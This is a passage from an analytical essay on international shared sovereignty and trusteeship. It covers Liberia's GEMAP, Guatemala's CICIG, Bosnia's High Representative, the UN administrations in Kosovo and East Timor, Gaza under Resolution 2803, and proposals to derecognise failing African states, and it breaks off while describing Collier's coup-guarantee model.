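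*Final Evaluation of USAID GEMAP Activities* (Cohen, Mohan and colleagues, 2010) found considerable improvement. Government revenue rose by 37 per cent in the first year after taxpayers began paying through banks with a standard slip, though some of the increase may have come from the post-war recovery. Closer monitoring of fuel purchases saved an estimated $9.5 million in 2009. The controllers also moved staff pay from cash to cheques, which made it harder to skim wages or invent employees. USAID, the American aid agency that funded this work, also commissioned the evaluation. The evaluators criticised the programme for measuring its activities more carefully than their effects.

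The foreign controllers handed their co-signing powers to Liberian counterparts in September and October 2009. Six months later the evaluators had found no slippage, though they thought the programme's planned end in August 2010 was too early for its newer projects. A five-year, $45 million successor focused on building the government's own capacity, according to the Addis Tax Initiative's *Governance and Economic Management Support (GEMS)*.

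Liberia's later record is less encouraging. Its score on Transparency International's index of perceived corruption, where higher is better, fell from 41 in 2012 to 25 in 2023. Perceptions are an imprecise measure, and new accounting procedures can survive while politicians find other ways to steal. Still, most observers did not consider Liberia's government clean after GEMAP.

Liberia differed from Chad in two important ways. It still depended heavily on aid, so donors kept their leverage. And Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, who won the presidency soon after the agreement, publicly supported GEMAP. Cohen and colleagues report that many of their interviewees considered her support central to its success, though she sometimes avoided intervening for political reasons.

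### Foreign investigators in Guatemala

The International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG) put foreign investigators inside the country's justice system. In *Sovereignty Sharing in Fragile States*, Ciorciari writes that Guatemala's government accepted it in 2007 under pressure from abroad and from a public angry about violence and corruption. The UN appointed its head. CICIG could investigate complex crimes, including crimes by serving officials, but it needed Guatemalan prosecutors to bring the cases. Ciorciari doubts that many of the foreign governments sponsoring it would have tolerated such a body at home.

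CICIG's best-known case exposed a customs fraud network in 2015. The vice-president and then the president, Otto Pérez Molina, resigned, and a court convicted both in 2022. By the time CICIG closed, its joint work with prosecutors had led to roughly 400 convictions. These results would have been unlikely without foreign investigators whom the president could not dismiss or promote, but the Guatemalan prosecutors, judges and protesters who supported them were just as necessary.

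CICIG then investigated the campaign finances of the next president, Jimmy Morales. In 2017 he tried to expel CICIG's head, but the Constitutional Court blocked him. The following year he announced that he would not renew its mandate, and it closed in September 2019. In 2021 the attorney general dismissed the leading anti-corruption prosecutor, who fled the country. Other prosecutors and judges who had worked on CICIG's cases also went into exile. The convictions showed what an independent prosecution service could do, but the service still depended on CICIG for its independence.

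Honduras and El Salvador copied the model cautiously, each setting up a commission with the Organization of American States. The Honduran commission had narrower powers than CICIG. Each government ended its commission within a few years.

### What the comparative studies found

The political scientist Aila Matanock has studied such deals, in which a government voluntarily hands state functions to outsiders, and calls them governance delegation agreements. *External Actors, State-Building, and Service Provision in Areas of Limited Statehood* (Krasner and Risse 2014) summarises her work. Under deep delegation, foreigners hold official posts and are exempt from national law, as in the Australian-led mission that the Solomon Islands invited in 2003 to restore order. Under shallow delegation, they have narrower powers, as in Guatemala. Matanock argues that leaders accept deep delegation only when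 they have no other option, because they give up so much authority.

She also analysed UN peacekeeping missions under Chapter VI of the Charter, which need the host government's consent, and found that they significantly reduced violence. In the same journal issue, David Lake and Christopher Fariss examined trusteeships, using data that also included missions under Chapter VII, which do not need consent. They found no relationship between trusteeship and public services. Krasner and Risse take this contrast as evidence that contracting works better than imposition.

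That may be right, but the two studies measured different outcomes. Governments may also be more willing to invite peacekeepers when the fighting is already easier to stop, so consent could partly be a sign of an easier case. And keeping armed groups apart is much simpler than reforming a finance ministry.

Ciorciari looked more closely at fewer cases, comparing six well-funded ventures: mixed courts of local and foreign judges in Sierra Leone, Cambodia and Lebanon, international police in Timor-Leste, GEMAP, and CICIG. He and his sources recorded more than 150 interviews with officials, diplomats and civil society leaders between 2016 and 2019. His main finding is that an arrangement's results depend on its political foundations. It can work well when the host government, the outsiders and the public want compatible things, even for selfish reasons.

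Most of the arrangements lacked this support. Governments signed them during crises, often on vague terms that hid disagreements about who could do what. Foreign staff could deliver some services, such as trials or controls on spending, but rarely achieved lasting reform. Reform was especially difficult because it often required the cooperation of officials whose power it would limit. Ciorciari's finding is more persuasive because he chose the ventures with the most money and support, and poorly funded ones would presumably have done worse.

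### Whether consent makes it legitimate

Krasner answers the charge of colonialism by saying that the government agreed. The strength of this answer depends partly on what the government would have lost by refusing. Liberia's transitional government risked losing the aid it needed to function, and the Ottomans would have lost access to credit. Chad would have had to wait for its oil income, possibly for years.

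Consent can still count when refusing would have severe consequences. A patient who agrees to surgery because the alternative is death still consents, and a lender may reasonably refuse to finance a government that steals. It matters more whether the outsider caused the bad alternative. A donor that declines to fund a corrupt ministry withholds something the government had no right to. Krasner's proposed import ban, however, would press a producer to sign by taking away trade it could otherwise have had. That is closer to a threat than to an offer, even if the purpose is to help the producer's citizens.

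Governments also consent on behalf of people who may not have chosen them. Déby's government accepted the revenue law after elections that observers considered rigged. In Liberia the signatories were unelected, and West African investigators were looking into corruption in the office of the government's chairman. The elected president later supported GEMAP, which gave it a stronger claim to Liberians' consent than the original signature had. In Lebanon, the government negotiated a mixed court with the UN to try the killers of former prime minister Rafiq Hariri, but domestic disputes prevented ratification. The Security Council then created the court under Chapter VII, which did not require Lebanon's consent.

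A foreign power could dispense with consent altogether by arguing that officials who steal public money have no standing to refuse shared sovereignty on their people's behalf. Krasner does not make this argument.

Another test is whether the state can leave. Guatemala could leave by letting a mandate expire and Chad by repaying its loans, while GEMAP had a planned end. These exits make it harder to call the arrangements colonial. However, the right to leave belonged to the government rather than the public, and the Guatemalan president who used it was himself under investigation. Ciorciari finds that withdrawal often becomes easier with time, as the state regains strength and outsiders lose interest or become too committed to pull out themselves. Making exit harder would protect the reforms but weaken the claim that the state still consents.

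Krasner accepts that consent comes in degrees. He argues that an agreement has more legitimacy the more it appears to result from symmetrical rather than highly unequal bargaining, and that even an arrangement a government accepted under duress can last only if it becomes self-enforcing. The first point is sensible, but in Chad more equal bargaining made the agreement worse for the public. Once the government could negotiate on roughly equal terms, it used its stronger position to remove the savings fund and spend more on the army. The second point explains why an arrangement survives, but not whether it is fair.

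Ciorciari thinks consent is usually too compromised to justify these arrangements by itself, and that they must earn legitimacy by serving people noticeably better than the state did. By that standard, GEMAP and CICIG had a good claim to legitimacy while they were working. But outsiders can meet the standard only after they have taken up their powers, so it is little help to a government deciding whether to sign.

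## Neotrusteeship: outside rule until a government is judged ready

Shared sovereignty requires a government that can sign an agreement and carry out its part. Some territories have no such government after a war, or have never had one of their own. Since the early 1990s, foreign states and international bodies have governed several of these territories as neotrustees, promising to leave once local people could take over. Neotrusteeship takes more authority from the inhabitants than shared sovereignty does, because they lose control of their own government until they are judged ready to run it, usually by the outsiders who govern them.

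### From conservatorship to neotrusteeship

Gerald Helman, a former American diplomat, and Steven Ratner, an international lawyer, proposed a UN "conservatorship" in a 1992 article called "Saving Failed States". They borrowed the idea from domestic law, under which a court can appoint a conservator for someone who cannot manage their own affairs. The UN would play this role for failed states in three degrees. It would advise and assist a weak government that still functioned. A government in worse condition would delegate some of its powers to the UN, as Cambodia's warring factions had agreed to do in 1991. In the worst cases the UN would govern directly, though this would require amending the Charter, which bars trusteeship over member states.

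The analogy leaves out the court that supervises a conservator. The person under conservatorship can ask that court to end the arrangement. No international court has that role, so the UN would have appointed the conservator, supervised it and decided when its work was finished.

The Security Council and the parties to peace agreements set up outside administrations case by case, without UN members ever amending the Charter. Fearon and Laitin (2004), in *Neotrusteeship and the Problem of Weak States*, explain why these spread. Collapsed states harm many countries at once, often enough in total to justify action, but no single country loses enough to act alone. The world already had twenty-four civil wars by the mid-1980s, as many as in 2002, but the response changed. The Security Council authorised some forty-five peacekeeping missions between 1988 and the early 2000s, compared with thirteen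 in the previous forty years.

Fearon and Laitin accept that neotrusteeship resembles classical empire in how much foreigners control politics and the economy, and they offer "postmodern imperialism" as a more provocative name for it. But an empire had a single ruler who claimed a monopoly in its territory, while Bosnia and Kosovo had a jumble of foreign armies, UN agencies, charities and local institutions. Trustees also usually seek an international mandate, and they want to leave as soon as possible, whereas imperial rulers expected to stay. The wish to leave is a poor guide to how long trustees stay. Bosnia was still under international supervision in 2026, thirty-one years after its war ended.

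### Finding, coordinating and supervising the trustees

Fearon and Laitin identify four problems with neotrusteeship as governments practised it in the 1990s: recruitment, coordination, accountability and exit.

Recruiting peacekeepers is difficult because many countries benefit from order in a collapsed state, but each would rather have another country provide it. Rich countries supply money but avoid casualties, so poorer countries supply most of the UN's soldiers in return for pay, prestige or political favours. A UN panel complained in 2000 that some of these soldiers arrived without rifles, and others with rifles but no helmets. Fearon and Laitin therefore want a lead state or regional alliance with a capable army and its own reasons to get involved, as Australia had in East Timor and Britain in Sierra Leone. India had already objected that countries with an interest in a conflict are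 often part of it. Fearon and Laitin call this a valid concern, but think an interested peacekeeper may be better than none.

Fearon and Laitin also want the rebuilt state to pay part of the cost. The World Bank or the International Monetary Fund would lend it money for peacekeeping and police, and it would repay the loans from taxes once basic security and trade had returned. Cyprus had been paying a third of the cost of its UN force since 1993, and Kuwait had paid half the cost of the mission on its border with Iraq, but both had working governments, and Kuwait was rich. A collapsed state may have no legitimate government that can borrow on its citizens' behalf. They raise this objection themselves and answer that the UN has become skilled at helping to create plausibly legitimate authorities through elections or negotiation.

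Coordination fails when too many organisations work without a common plan. In 1999 an American colonel in Bosnia had 458 charities and similar groups on his register. In Somalia in 1992, relief agencies were paying ransoms for staff whom their own local employees had kidnapped, and warlords spent the money on weapons, which made relief work harder. American officials and the head of a charity then began daily meetings between soldiers and relief workers, and Fearon and Laitin think every such mission should hold them. They also recommend common training for peacekeepers and, above all, a lead state that assigns the tasks. They would not give the UN that role, because it could not fight one side and later mediate as a neutral party. UN soldiers also take orders from both their own capitals and UN commanders.

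Without supervision, a lead state's army can abuse the people it came to protect. Fearon and Laitin want a successor to the Trusteeship Council, which once supervised trustees. The lead state would report to committees of the General Assembly on which countries supplying troops would have preferential representation. UN investigators could expose abuses but not prosecute them, because fear of prosecution would deter states from volunteering.

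Their model was the UN observer mission that monitored Russian-led peacekeepers in Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia. They admitted that the observers depended on those peacekeepers for protection. In 2008 Russia went to war with Georgia and recognised Abkhazia as independent, and in 2009 it vetoed the renewal of the observers' mandate. A General Assembly committee would be harder to veto, but it would still need the lead state's cooperation to investigate on the ground.

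### Why a favoured leader may not want the trustee to leave

Fearon and Laitin call the search for an exit strategy "delusional" if it means returning full control of security by a fixed date in the near future. Outsiders can leave safely only when the state can keep order, and its inability to do so often helped cause the war.

Foreign troops may also discourage local leaders from building a state that could manage without them. Suppose outsiders support a president who controls the capital. If the president trains a competent army and police force, the foreign troops have less reason to stay, and some of the new officers may become rivals. The president can avoid both risks by not building these forces and keeping the foreign troops' protection for free.

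An example with invented numbers illustrates this incentive. Suppose holding office is worth 100 a year to the president, who has a 95 per cent chance of staying in power for the year while the foreign troops are there. Building a working state would raise the value of office to 115, but the troops would leave and the president's chance of staying in power would fall to 75 per cent. Doing nothing is then worth 0.95 × 100, or 95, and building the state is worth 0.75 × 115, or about 86. The president does nothing, although most citizens would be better off with a working state.

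Making the government pay for the troops could reverse its choice. If the troops cost the government 15 a year, doing nothing would be worth 0.95 × 85, or about 81, less than 86. Fearon and Laitin add that people who pay taxes watch how their government spends the money. They point to Somaliland, which was not eligible for this kind of international help but ran effective institutions by taxing the trade in camels and goats.

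Laitin and Ronald Suny had earlier suggested a similar arrangement for Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region that Azerbaijan had lost in a war. If Azerbaijan recovered the region, it would pay for peacekeepers to protect the Armenians until the Armenians voted to send them home. This would have given the government a financial reason to earn the Armenians' trust. The parties never adopted the plan. Azerbaijan took the region back by force between 2020 and 2023, and almost all the Armenians fled.

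A charge for peacekeeping works only if the people making the decision bear the cost. A president can pass it on to the public by cutting schools and clinics, and a government that cannot collect taxes cannot pay. The trustee would also have to take money from a government it was trying to keep in power.

Afghanistan is the most striking case of dependence. Zalmay Khalilzad, an American envoy there, warned in 2002 of "security welfare states". The Afghan government collapsed in August 2021 as American forces left, after almost twenty years of foreign training and money. The collapse fits the argument about incentives, but incentives aren't the only explanation. The United States had negotiated its departure directly with the Taliban, in talks that Khalilzad led, and had withdrawn the contractors who kept Afghan aircraft flying.

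### Bosnia's High Representative

Fearon and Laitin doubted that full sovereignty was the right goal for Bosnia and Kosovo, because people there disagreed about the state's borders. They suggested handing power to governments that international organisations would keep monitoring. Bosnia has had something like this since the Dayton Peace Agreement ended its war in 1995. The agreement left a weak central government over two autonomous entities, the mainly Serb Republika Srpska and the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina, where most Bosniaks and Croats live. It also created the post of High Representative, an international official who oversees how the agreement's civilian terms are carried out.

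The Peace Implementation Council, a group of states and organisations that oversees the agreement, greatly strengthened the office of High Representative at a conference in Bonn in December 1997. The "Bonn powers" allow the High Representative to impose laws and remove public officials (Xinhua, *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative*, 2026). Bosnia kept its UN seat and its elected governments, but the High Representative, a foreigner, could overrule those governments.

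High Representatives used the powers to impose useful measures that Bosnia's politicians would not agree on, including a common flag, a citizenship law and a state court. In 1998 they introduced vehicle number plates that did not reveal which entity a driver came from, making it much safer to cross the old front line. But the powers also allowed sweeping punishment. In June 2004 Paddy Ashdown, a British politician who then held the office, dismissed about sixty Bosnian Serb politicians and officials in one day because the authorities had failed to help arrest war crimes suspects.

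Bosnia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2000 that it could review laws the High Representative had imposed, because he was acting in place of parliament. Officials he dismissed could not get such a review. In 2005 the Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, criticised dismissals without a fair hearing or independent review. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2006 that Bosnia had to give dismissed people a remedy, but the High Representative then issued an order blocking any review of his decisions. The European Court of Human Rights refused to hear the officials' complaints in 2007 because it found that the High Representative's acts were the responsibility of the UN, over which it had no jurisdiction.

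The Peace Implementation Council originally planned to close the office in 2007, but postponed the date and in 2008 replaced it with a test called "5+2", a set of five objectives and two conditions. The objectives include settling who owns state property, and one of the conditions is a positive assessment of the country by the Council's own steering board. The governments that run the office therefore also decide when Bosnia can do without it. According to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), France, Britain and the United States have traditionally opposed any timetable for closure that does not refer to the test.

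The exit problem takes a different form in Bosnia, where local leaders can leave unpopular compromises to the High Representative and avoid blame from their voters. This probably explains only part of the deadlock, because the Dayton agreement also gave each of the three main groups ways to block decisions, and some Bosnian Serb leaders do not want the central state to succeed.

The most recent permanent High Representative, the German politician Christian Schmidt, took office in 2021 without the Security Council's endorsement. In 2023 he made it a crime to defy his decisions. Milorad Dodik, the president of Republika Srpska, signed laws rejecting Schmidt's authority, and in 2025 a Bosnian court sentenced Dodik to a year in prison and banned him from political office for six years. The court was independent of Schmidt, but it applied an offence he had written to protect his own authority.

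Schmidt announced his resignation in May 2026. *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a produžilo mandat EUFOR-u, većina poduprla OHR* (2026), in the Croatian newspaper Glas Slavonije, reports that he was under pressure from the Trump administration. The steering board met in June but could not agree on a successor. The United States, which had supported the Italian diplomat Antonio Zanardi Landi, blamed divisions among the Europeans and announced that it would reconsider its own role, according to European Western Balkans' *The US will reconsider its role in the current international presence* (2026). On 30 June the board made Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, acting High Representative and aimed to name a permanent one by 14 July, according to the Office of the High Representative's *Statement of the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council* (2026).

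The board missed that date. The European Union wants a citizen of one of its member states in the post, its ambassador told the Security Council (EEAS, *EU Statement*, 2026). Russia wants the office closed and argues that Dayton makes no provision for an acting High Representative, according to the Bosnian broadcaster Federalna (*Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a danas o BiH*, 2026). On 2 December Crishock confirmed that consultations were still under way (Federalna, *Crishock nakon sjednice PIC-a*, 2026).

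Bosnians elected new leaders on 4 October 2026 but had no vote on who could overrule them. Most members of the Security Council still supported the office and its executive powers that month, Glas Slavonije reported. Crishock warned in his October report that Republika Srpska was bypassing state institutions and gradually separating from Bosnia in practice, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Izvještaj Ureda visokog predstavnika u BiH*. Supporters of the office can take this as a sign that Bosnia still needs supervision, while opponents can conclude that three decades of it have failed.

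### The UN in Kosovo and East Timor

In 1999 the Security Council gave UN officials full power to govern two territories. In Kosovo, Yugoslav forces had driven out hundreds of thousands of Albanians before NATO's bombing forced the troops out. In East Timor, militias backed by the Indonesian army had burned and killed after the people voted for independence. The head of each UN mission could make laws, appoint and remove officials, and run the courts.

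In Kosovo, the UN ran the police and civil administration, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe built political institutions, the European Union took charge of the economy, and NATO provided security under its own command. In East Timor, a single UN mission did almost everything, and it also commanded the peacekeepers after an Australian-led force had restored order.

*Kosovo and Timor-Leste* compares the two and finds that the state and economy were gradually growing stronger in Timor-Leste (East Timor's name since independence), while Kosovo still had high unemployment, low growth, corruption and organised crime. The article attributes many of Kosovo's problems to the division of responsibility among the outsiders.

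This supports Fearon and Laitin's call for unified leadership, although the UN, which they considered unsuited to leading, took over in East Timor after the first few months. But two cases are too few to isolate the cause. More than three-quarters of East Timorese voters had chosen independence and Indonesia accepted the result, whereas Serbia still claims Kosovo. East Timor also had oil and gas revenue. The contrast in results is also less clear than it first appears. Kosovo has a considerably higher income per person. In 2006, four years after East Timor's independence, fighting within its security forces drove about 150,000 people from their homes, and the government had to invite foreign troops back.

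Ford and Oppenheim (2008), in *Neotrusteeship or Mistrusteeship?*, describe a danger common to both administrations, which they call "authority creep". UN mandates are vague about how much power administrators must share with local politicians, and administrators have little time, so they tend to decide alone rather than wait for a consensus. Ford and Oppenheim think this could make future missions harder to set up. Leaders of armed factions often accept outside rule because it promises them a share of legal authority, and they may refuse if they see administrators keeping all of it. China and Russia may also become less willing to approve new missions.

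East Timorese leaders soon made this complaint, and in 2000 the UN formed a joint cabinet with half its posts for Timorese. In Kosovo, elected institutions took over many functions from 2001, but the UN administrator kept the final say. People there could complain to an ombudsman and later to a human rights panel, but both could only make recommendations. The panel found many violations, but the UN did not pay the compensation the panel recommended.

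| | Bosnia | Kosovo | East Timor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' powers | Impose laws and dismiss officials, over the heads of elected governments | All legislative and executive authority, and control of the courts | The same, with a joint cabinet from 2000 |
| Duration | Since 1995, with closure tied to the "5+2" test | From June 1999, with no end date; the UN lost most of its governing role after Kosovo declared independence in 2008 | October 1999 to May 2002 |
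| Review of decisions | The Constitutional Court can review imposed laws; dismissed officials have no appeal | An ombudsman and an advisory panel, neither with binding powers | No local body could overrule the administrator |
| Results | No return to war, but political deadlock and a continuing threat of secession | Elected government, but disputed statehood | Independence and UN membership, then a security crisis in 2006 |

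The shortest administration was the one whose goal everyone had accepted at the start. Those in Bosnia and Kosovo lasted much longer because the parties disagreed about what each territory should become, and better administration could not settle that disagreement.

### A test across countries

Krasner and Risse contrasted Lake and Fariss's negative finding on trusteeship with the better record of invited peacekeepers. Lake and Fariss present the theory and test behind that finding in *Why International Trusteeship Fails*. They argue that earlier theories of state-building ignored the interests of the people involved. The international community may want a capable state, but the trustee and the local politicians each have their own aims.

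Lake argues in later work that a country willing to bear the cost of rebuilding another usually wants something from its future government, such as help against terrorists or a rival power. It therefore backs leaders who will provide this, even if they have little support at home. Such leaders depend on rewarding their followers, so they have less reason to build institutions that serve everyone. If Lake is right, Fearon and Laitin's remedy for recruitment makes the exit problem worse, because the interest that makes a lead state volunteer also influences which local leaders it backs.

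Outsiders usually take over places in terrible condition, so a simple comparison of countries with and without trustees would be biased against trusteeship. Lake and Fariss therefore used a matched sample, comparing countries under trusteeship with similar countries that had none. They measured a state's capacity by the public services it provided, and found no evidence that trusteeship improved either.

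The finding is limited by the small number of cases. Ford and Oppenheim list only five UN missions since 1989 that took on this level of governing authority, in Namibia, Cambodia, eastern Croatia, East Timor and Kosovo. The Chapter VII missions in Lake and Fariss's data enlarge the sample, but if outsiders governed very little in some of them, including those missions could hide a real effect.

A comparison of only a few countries can miss a real effect of trusteeship. Suppose researchers compare child vaccination rates in ten countries with trustees and ten without, and that rates typically vary by 20 percentage points from country to country. The two groups' averages would typically differ by about 9 points through chance alone, so if trusteeship really raised vaccination by 5 points, the researchers would probably fail to detect it. Good matching reduces this problem, but it can only account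 for differences that somebody has measured, and some, such as hatred left over from a war, are hard to measure.

Lake and Fariss found no improvement in public services. This is all the more telling because foreign agencies often run clinics and schools during a trusteeship, which should make services look better than the state could manage alone. The result is a good reason to doubt that trusteeship produces capable states, but it does not show whether trusteeship prevents wars from restarting, which was the more urgent aim in Bosnia and Kosovo.

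### Gaza under Resolution 2803

The Security Council approved a new trusteeship, for Gaza, on 17 November 2025, with thirteen votes in favour and Russia and China abstaining. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025) welcomed the Board of Peace, chaired by President Donald Trump, as a "transitional administration". The Board supervises a committee of Palestinian technocrats that is to run daily services. The Council also authorised a temporary International Stabilization Force, which may use "all necessary measures" to carry out its mandate, including helping to disarm Hamas and other armed groups.

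The Board is to remain until the Palestinian Authority "has satisfactorily completed its reform program" and can "securely and effectively take back control of Gaza". The resolution does not assign anyone to certify either condition. It refers to "various proposals" for the reforms, including Trump's 2020 peace plan and a 2025 Saudi-French proposal, rather than setting out a single list. The 2020 plan made Israel and the United States joint judges of whether the Palestinians had met its criteria for statehood. The Saudi-French proposal gave weight to the Authority's own commitment to hold elections within a year.

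So in practice the Board will probably judge when its own rule should end. The Board of Peace's *Gaza Executive Board* page lists fourteen members, none of them Palestinian. They include ministers from the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, former British prime minister Tony Blair, and Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner.

The Palestinian Authority has no court or panel to appeal to if the Board finds its reforms inadequate. The Board must send the Security Council a written report every six months, but the resolution does not require it to give reasons for refusing a handover. The strongest check is that the Board's authority ends on 31 December 2027 unless the Council extends it, and any permanent member could veto an extension. In Kosovo, by contrast, the mandate had no end date, so any permanent member could keep it in force by vetoing its termination.

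Gaza would not necessarily return to Palestinian rule when the Board's authority expired. The resolution does not set out who would govern if that happened before the Authority was ready. Israel's withdrawal depends on standards that the Israeli army, the stabilisation force, the plan's guarantors and the United States will agree on. Even then, Israel may keep troops in a security perimeter until Gaza is "properly secure from any resurgent terror threat". The Authority could therefore complete every reform and still have to wait for others to decide that Gaza was safe.

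The reward for reform is also uncertain. The East Timorese could expect independence, but the resolution offers the Palestinian Authority at most the possibility of a path to self-determination and statehood, along with an American-led dialogue about a "political horizon". The Authority still has some reason to reform, because regaining control of Gaza would itself be valuable.

The main legal criticism is that the resolution puts conditions on a right that the Palestinians already have. The International Court of Justice held in a July 2024 advisory opinion that an occupying power cannot make the existence of the Palestinian people's right to self-determination subject to conditions. Francesca Albanese, the UN's special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, argued that the new resolution violated this right. Russia's ambassador compared the plan to the British mandate for Palestine,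 under which the Palestinians' views had counted for little. Critics can also point to Resolution 1514, in which the General Assembly rejected unreadiness as a reason to delay independence.

Defenders answer that the Security Council has the authority to create a temporary administration when it finds a threat to peace, as it did in Kosovo and East Timor. The Palestinian Authority welcomed the resolution, and Algeria, then an Arab member of the Council, voted for it. The Council's members also had a ceasefire to preserve and no other plan that Israel and the United States would accept.

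These are good arguments for an interim administration, but weaker ones for the resolution's wording on self-determination. The Court's statement concerned Israel as the occupying power, so it does not settle what the Security Council may do. But the resolution presents both self-determination and statehood as things the Palestinians might reach later, which is hard to reconcile with their already holding a right to self-determination. The Council could have made only the handover of Gaza depend on reform.

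In 2026 the main obstacles came from Israel. The Board of Peace put forward a road map in July, and by early August it was demanding that Israel comply with its plan while members of the Israeli cabinet tried to abandon the project (Nerozzi, 2026, *Board of Peace demands Netanyahu cease Gaza attacks killing civilians*). Israel rejected the road map, and the Board replied that it did not need Israel's acceptance yet because the agreement was between itself and Hamas (Nerozzi, 2026, *Board of Peace undeterred by Israel's rejection of peace plan*).

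Board official Gruenbaum told The Jerusalem Post that Israelis who wondered why Hamas had not begun to disarm "should ask their own government" (*Board of Peace urges Israel to advance Hamas disarmament framework*). The Palestinian Authority could do little about this dispute, even though its own return to Gaza depended on the outcome.

Israel agreed to the first deployment of the stabilisation force only in late 2026, about a year after the Council had authorised it. The Board was also pressing Israel to let Palestinian police recruits train in Egypt and return (The Jerusalem Post, *Board of Peace seeks to accelerate Gaza plan*). On 30 November Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's High Representative for Gaza, told the Security Council that Hamas and Israel were both to blame for the delays. He welcomed the deployment as a step towards "demilitarization and technocratic transition" (Naharnet,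 *Trump meets 'Board of Peace' on Gaza plan*, 2026). He also warned that there would be no peace plan to return to if the ceasefire collapsed (Kossaify, *Collapse of Gaza ceasefire would leave no peace plan to return to*, 2026). The Board then had thirteen months of its mandate left, and the Palestinian technocrats had not yet taken over daily government.

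## Proposals to withdraw protection from failing governments

Outsiders usually set up a neotrusteeship after a government has collapsed or lost a war. Since the 1990s, several scholars and officials have proposed acting while a government is still in office, by withdrawing protection it already has. The political scientists Jeffrey Herbst and Pierre Englebert wanted other countries to stop recognising the worst African states. The economist Paul Collier wanted to guarantee elected governments against coups and withdraw the guarantee from those that cheated. American officials argued that a state could lose its immunity from force if it did not control terrorists on its territory. Only this last condition has become regular practice.

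### Derecognising African states

Herbst first proposed "decertifying" failed states in 1996. *The Past and the Future of State Power in Africa* (Herbst, 2000) traced their failure partly to geography. Much of Africa is thinly populated, which makes it expensive to govern land far from the capital. Before colonial rule, a state's borders extended about as far as its power. After independence, African governments agreed to keep the colonial borders, so a ruler who controlled little beyond the capital could still claim the whole country. Herbst argues that this gap between borders and power led rulers to steal enough to ruin the economy, led services to favour the cities, and allowed rebels to build large armies in the countryside.

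Herbst wanted sovereignty to depend on control of territory again. Under his proposal, the United States would decertify a state, or stop treating it as sovereign, if it did not physically control parts of its territory. The United States would also consider recognising new states, and breakaway regions could take part in international organisations. Erdem and Leblebici add in *Herbst Chapter 9* that he saw decertification as a rare last resort. He found it ironic that the United States refused to recognise Cuba, Iran and North Korea, whose governments had too much control over their societies, while it recognised African states that had very little.

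Herbst's test was one of control, whereas Englebert's also covered how rulers treat their people. In a New York Times column of June 2010, reposted as *To save Africa, reject its states*, he argued as follows:

1. Other countries recognised the new African states before these had built institutions or become accountable to their citizens.
2. Recognition gave legal authority to whoever ran the state, and aid money came with it. Even minor officials could profit. Glickman, in *Africa*, a review of Englebert's 2009 book, notes that functionaries who have gone unpaid for months can still use their posts to extort bribes.
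3. Rulers therefore did not need their citizens' support, and many turned policing and taxation into extortion.
4. Without recognition, they would have to seek support at home or risk being overthrown.

Donor governments would tell the rulers of countries such as Chad, Congo, Equatorial Guinea and Sudan that they no longer recognised these countries as sovereign states. Both sides would close their embassies, the United Nations would expel the countries, and donors would stop all aid except to charities and other non-governmental groups. A state could regain recognition by giving its citizens a minimum of safety and basic rights.

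Englebert offered two precedents. Most governments stopped recognising Taiwan in the 1970s, and its ruling party later legalised opposition and held free elections. Somaliland's leaders had to bargain with clan elders because they had no recognition. Neither case closely resembles his proposal. Taiwan had an effective state and kept receiving American weapons, and it did not lift martial law until 1987, sixteen years after losing its UN seat. Somaliland had no recognition to withdraw. Saideman (2010), in *Past and Future of Africa*, also doubted that Somaliland's case proved much.

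Afghanistan is a discouraging later case. When the Taliban retook the country in 2021, no government recognised them, and donors cut off the aid that had paid for much of the state. The Taliban still closed secondary schools to girls and then barred women from universities. Isolation may push a ruler to bargain with groups that could overthrow him, but Afghan schoolgirls had no such power. Russia recognised the Taliban government in July 2025 although it had reversed neither decision.

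*Sorry, Africans, you are no longer allowed to have your own countries* (2010), a blog post from New York University's Development Research Institute, raised the further objection that Western governments had financed the tyrants and would now punish the tyrants' victims by leaving them stateless. It suggested cutting off the aid and letting citizens keep their countries. Cutting aid would remove much of the money in Englebert's second step at less risk to the population, though it would not affect income from oil or minerals.

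Derecognition would also weaken a country's legal defence against its neighbours, because only states can sue at the International Court of Justice. Congo, one of the four countries Englebert named, sued Uganda there for invading it. The Court ruled for Congo in 2005 and in 2022 ordered Uganda to pay $325 million.

Englebert did not describe what would replace a derecognised state. He accepted that warlords might seize mineral-rich areas, but answered that Africa already had warlords and violence. Derecognition could still produce more of both. Herbst's proposal to recognise whichever groups actually governed is a better answer, but it works only if such groups exist and are better than the government they replace.

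No government adopted either proposal. Englebert (2009) himself called the policy chapter of his book "Rational Policy Fantasies". Saideman predicted that China would veto any such step at the Security Council because China opposed interference and wanted African resources. A government can withdraw its own recognition without the Council, but the UN can expel a member only on the Council's recommendation. If only some countries close their embassies, the ruler can turn to the others. Kraxberger (2007), in *Failed States*, lists two more obstacles, diplomatic inertia and the major powers' consistent opposition to redrawing borders.

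The law also favours existing states. Woolaver (2019) describes a presumption that a state continues, so lawyers apply the test of effective government less strictly to an existing state than to a new one. Somalia shows how strong this presumption is. In November 1992 the UN Secretary-General reported that the country had no government able to request or permit outside force. According to Yoo (2010), in *Fixing Failed States*, the Security Council then authorised intervention by citing the "unique character" of the situation, to avoid acknowledging that the state had collapsed. Yoo, a former lawyer in the Bush administration, thinks this commitment to existing states is a mistake and that intervening countries should be allowed to change borders.

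Countries are more willing to withdraw recognition from a government than from a state. In 2019 more than fifty countries recognised Juan Guaidó, the leader of Venezuela's parliament, as the country's interim president instead of Nicolás Maduro. Venezuela remained a state, and Maduro's diplomats kept its UN seat. Withdrawing recognition only from the government spares a country's people the loss of their state, but in Venezuela it did not remove Maduro from power.

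### Collier's guarantee against coups

Collier, an Oxford economist, proposed in a 2009 book to offer rulers protection from their own armies, which many of them value more than an embassy. As Logan and Preble summarise it in *Fixing failed states*, outside powers would guarantee the security of governments that passed tests of democracy, and would withdraw the guarantee from those that failed and encourage coups against them. A ruler would join by pledging to hold clean elections.

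The bargain can be modeled as a game between a ruler, an army and an outside guarantor. The ruler decides whether to sign, and then whether to hold a clean election or a rigged one. The guarantor judges the election and keeps or withdraws its promise. The army then decides whether to attempt a coup. If it does, and the promise still stands, the guarantor decides whether to send troops.

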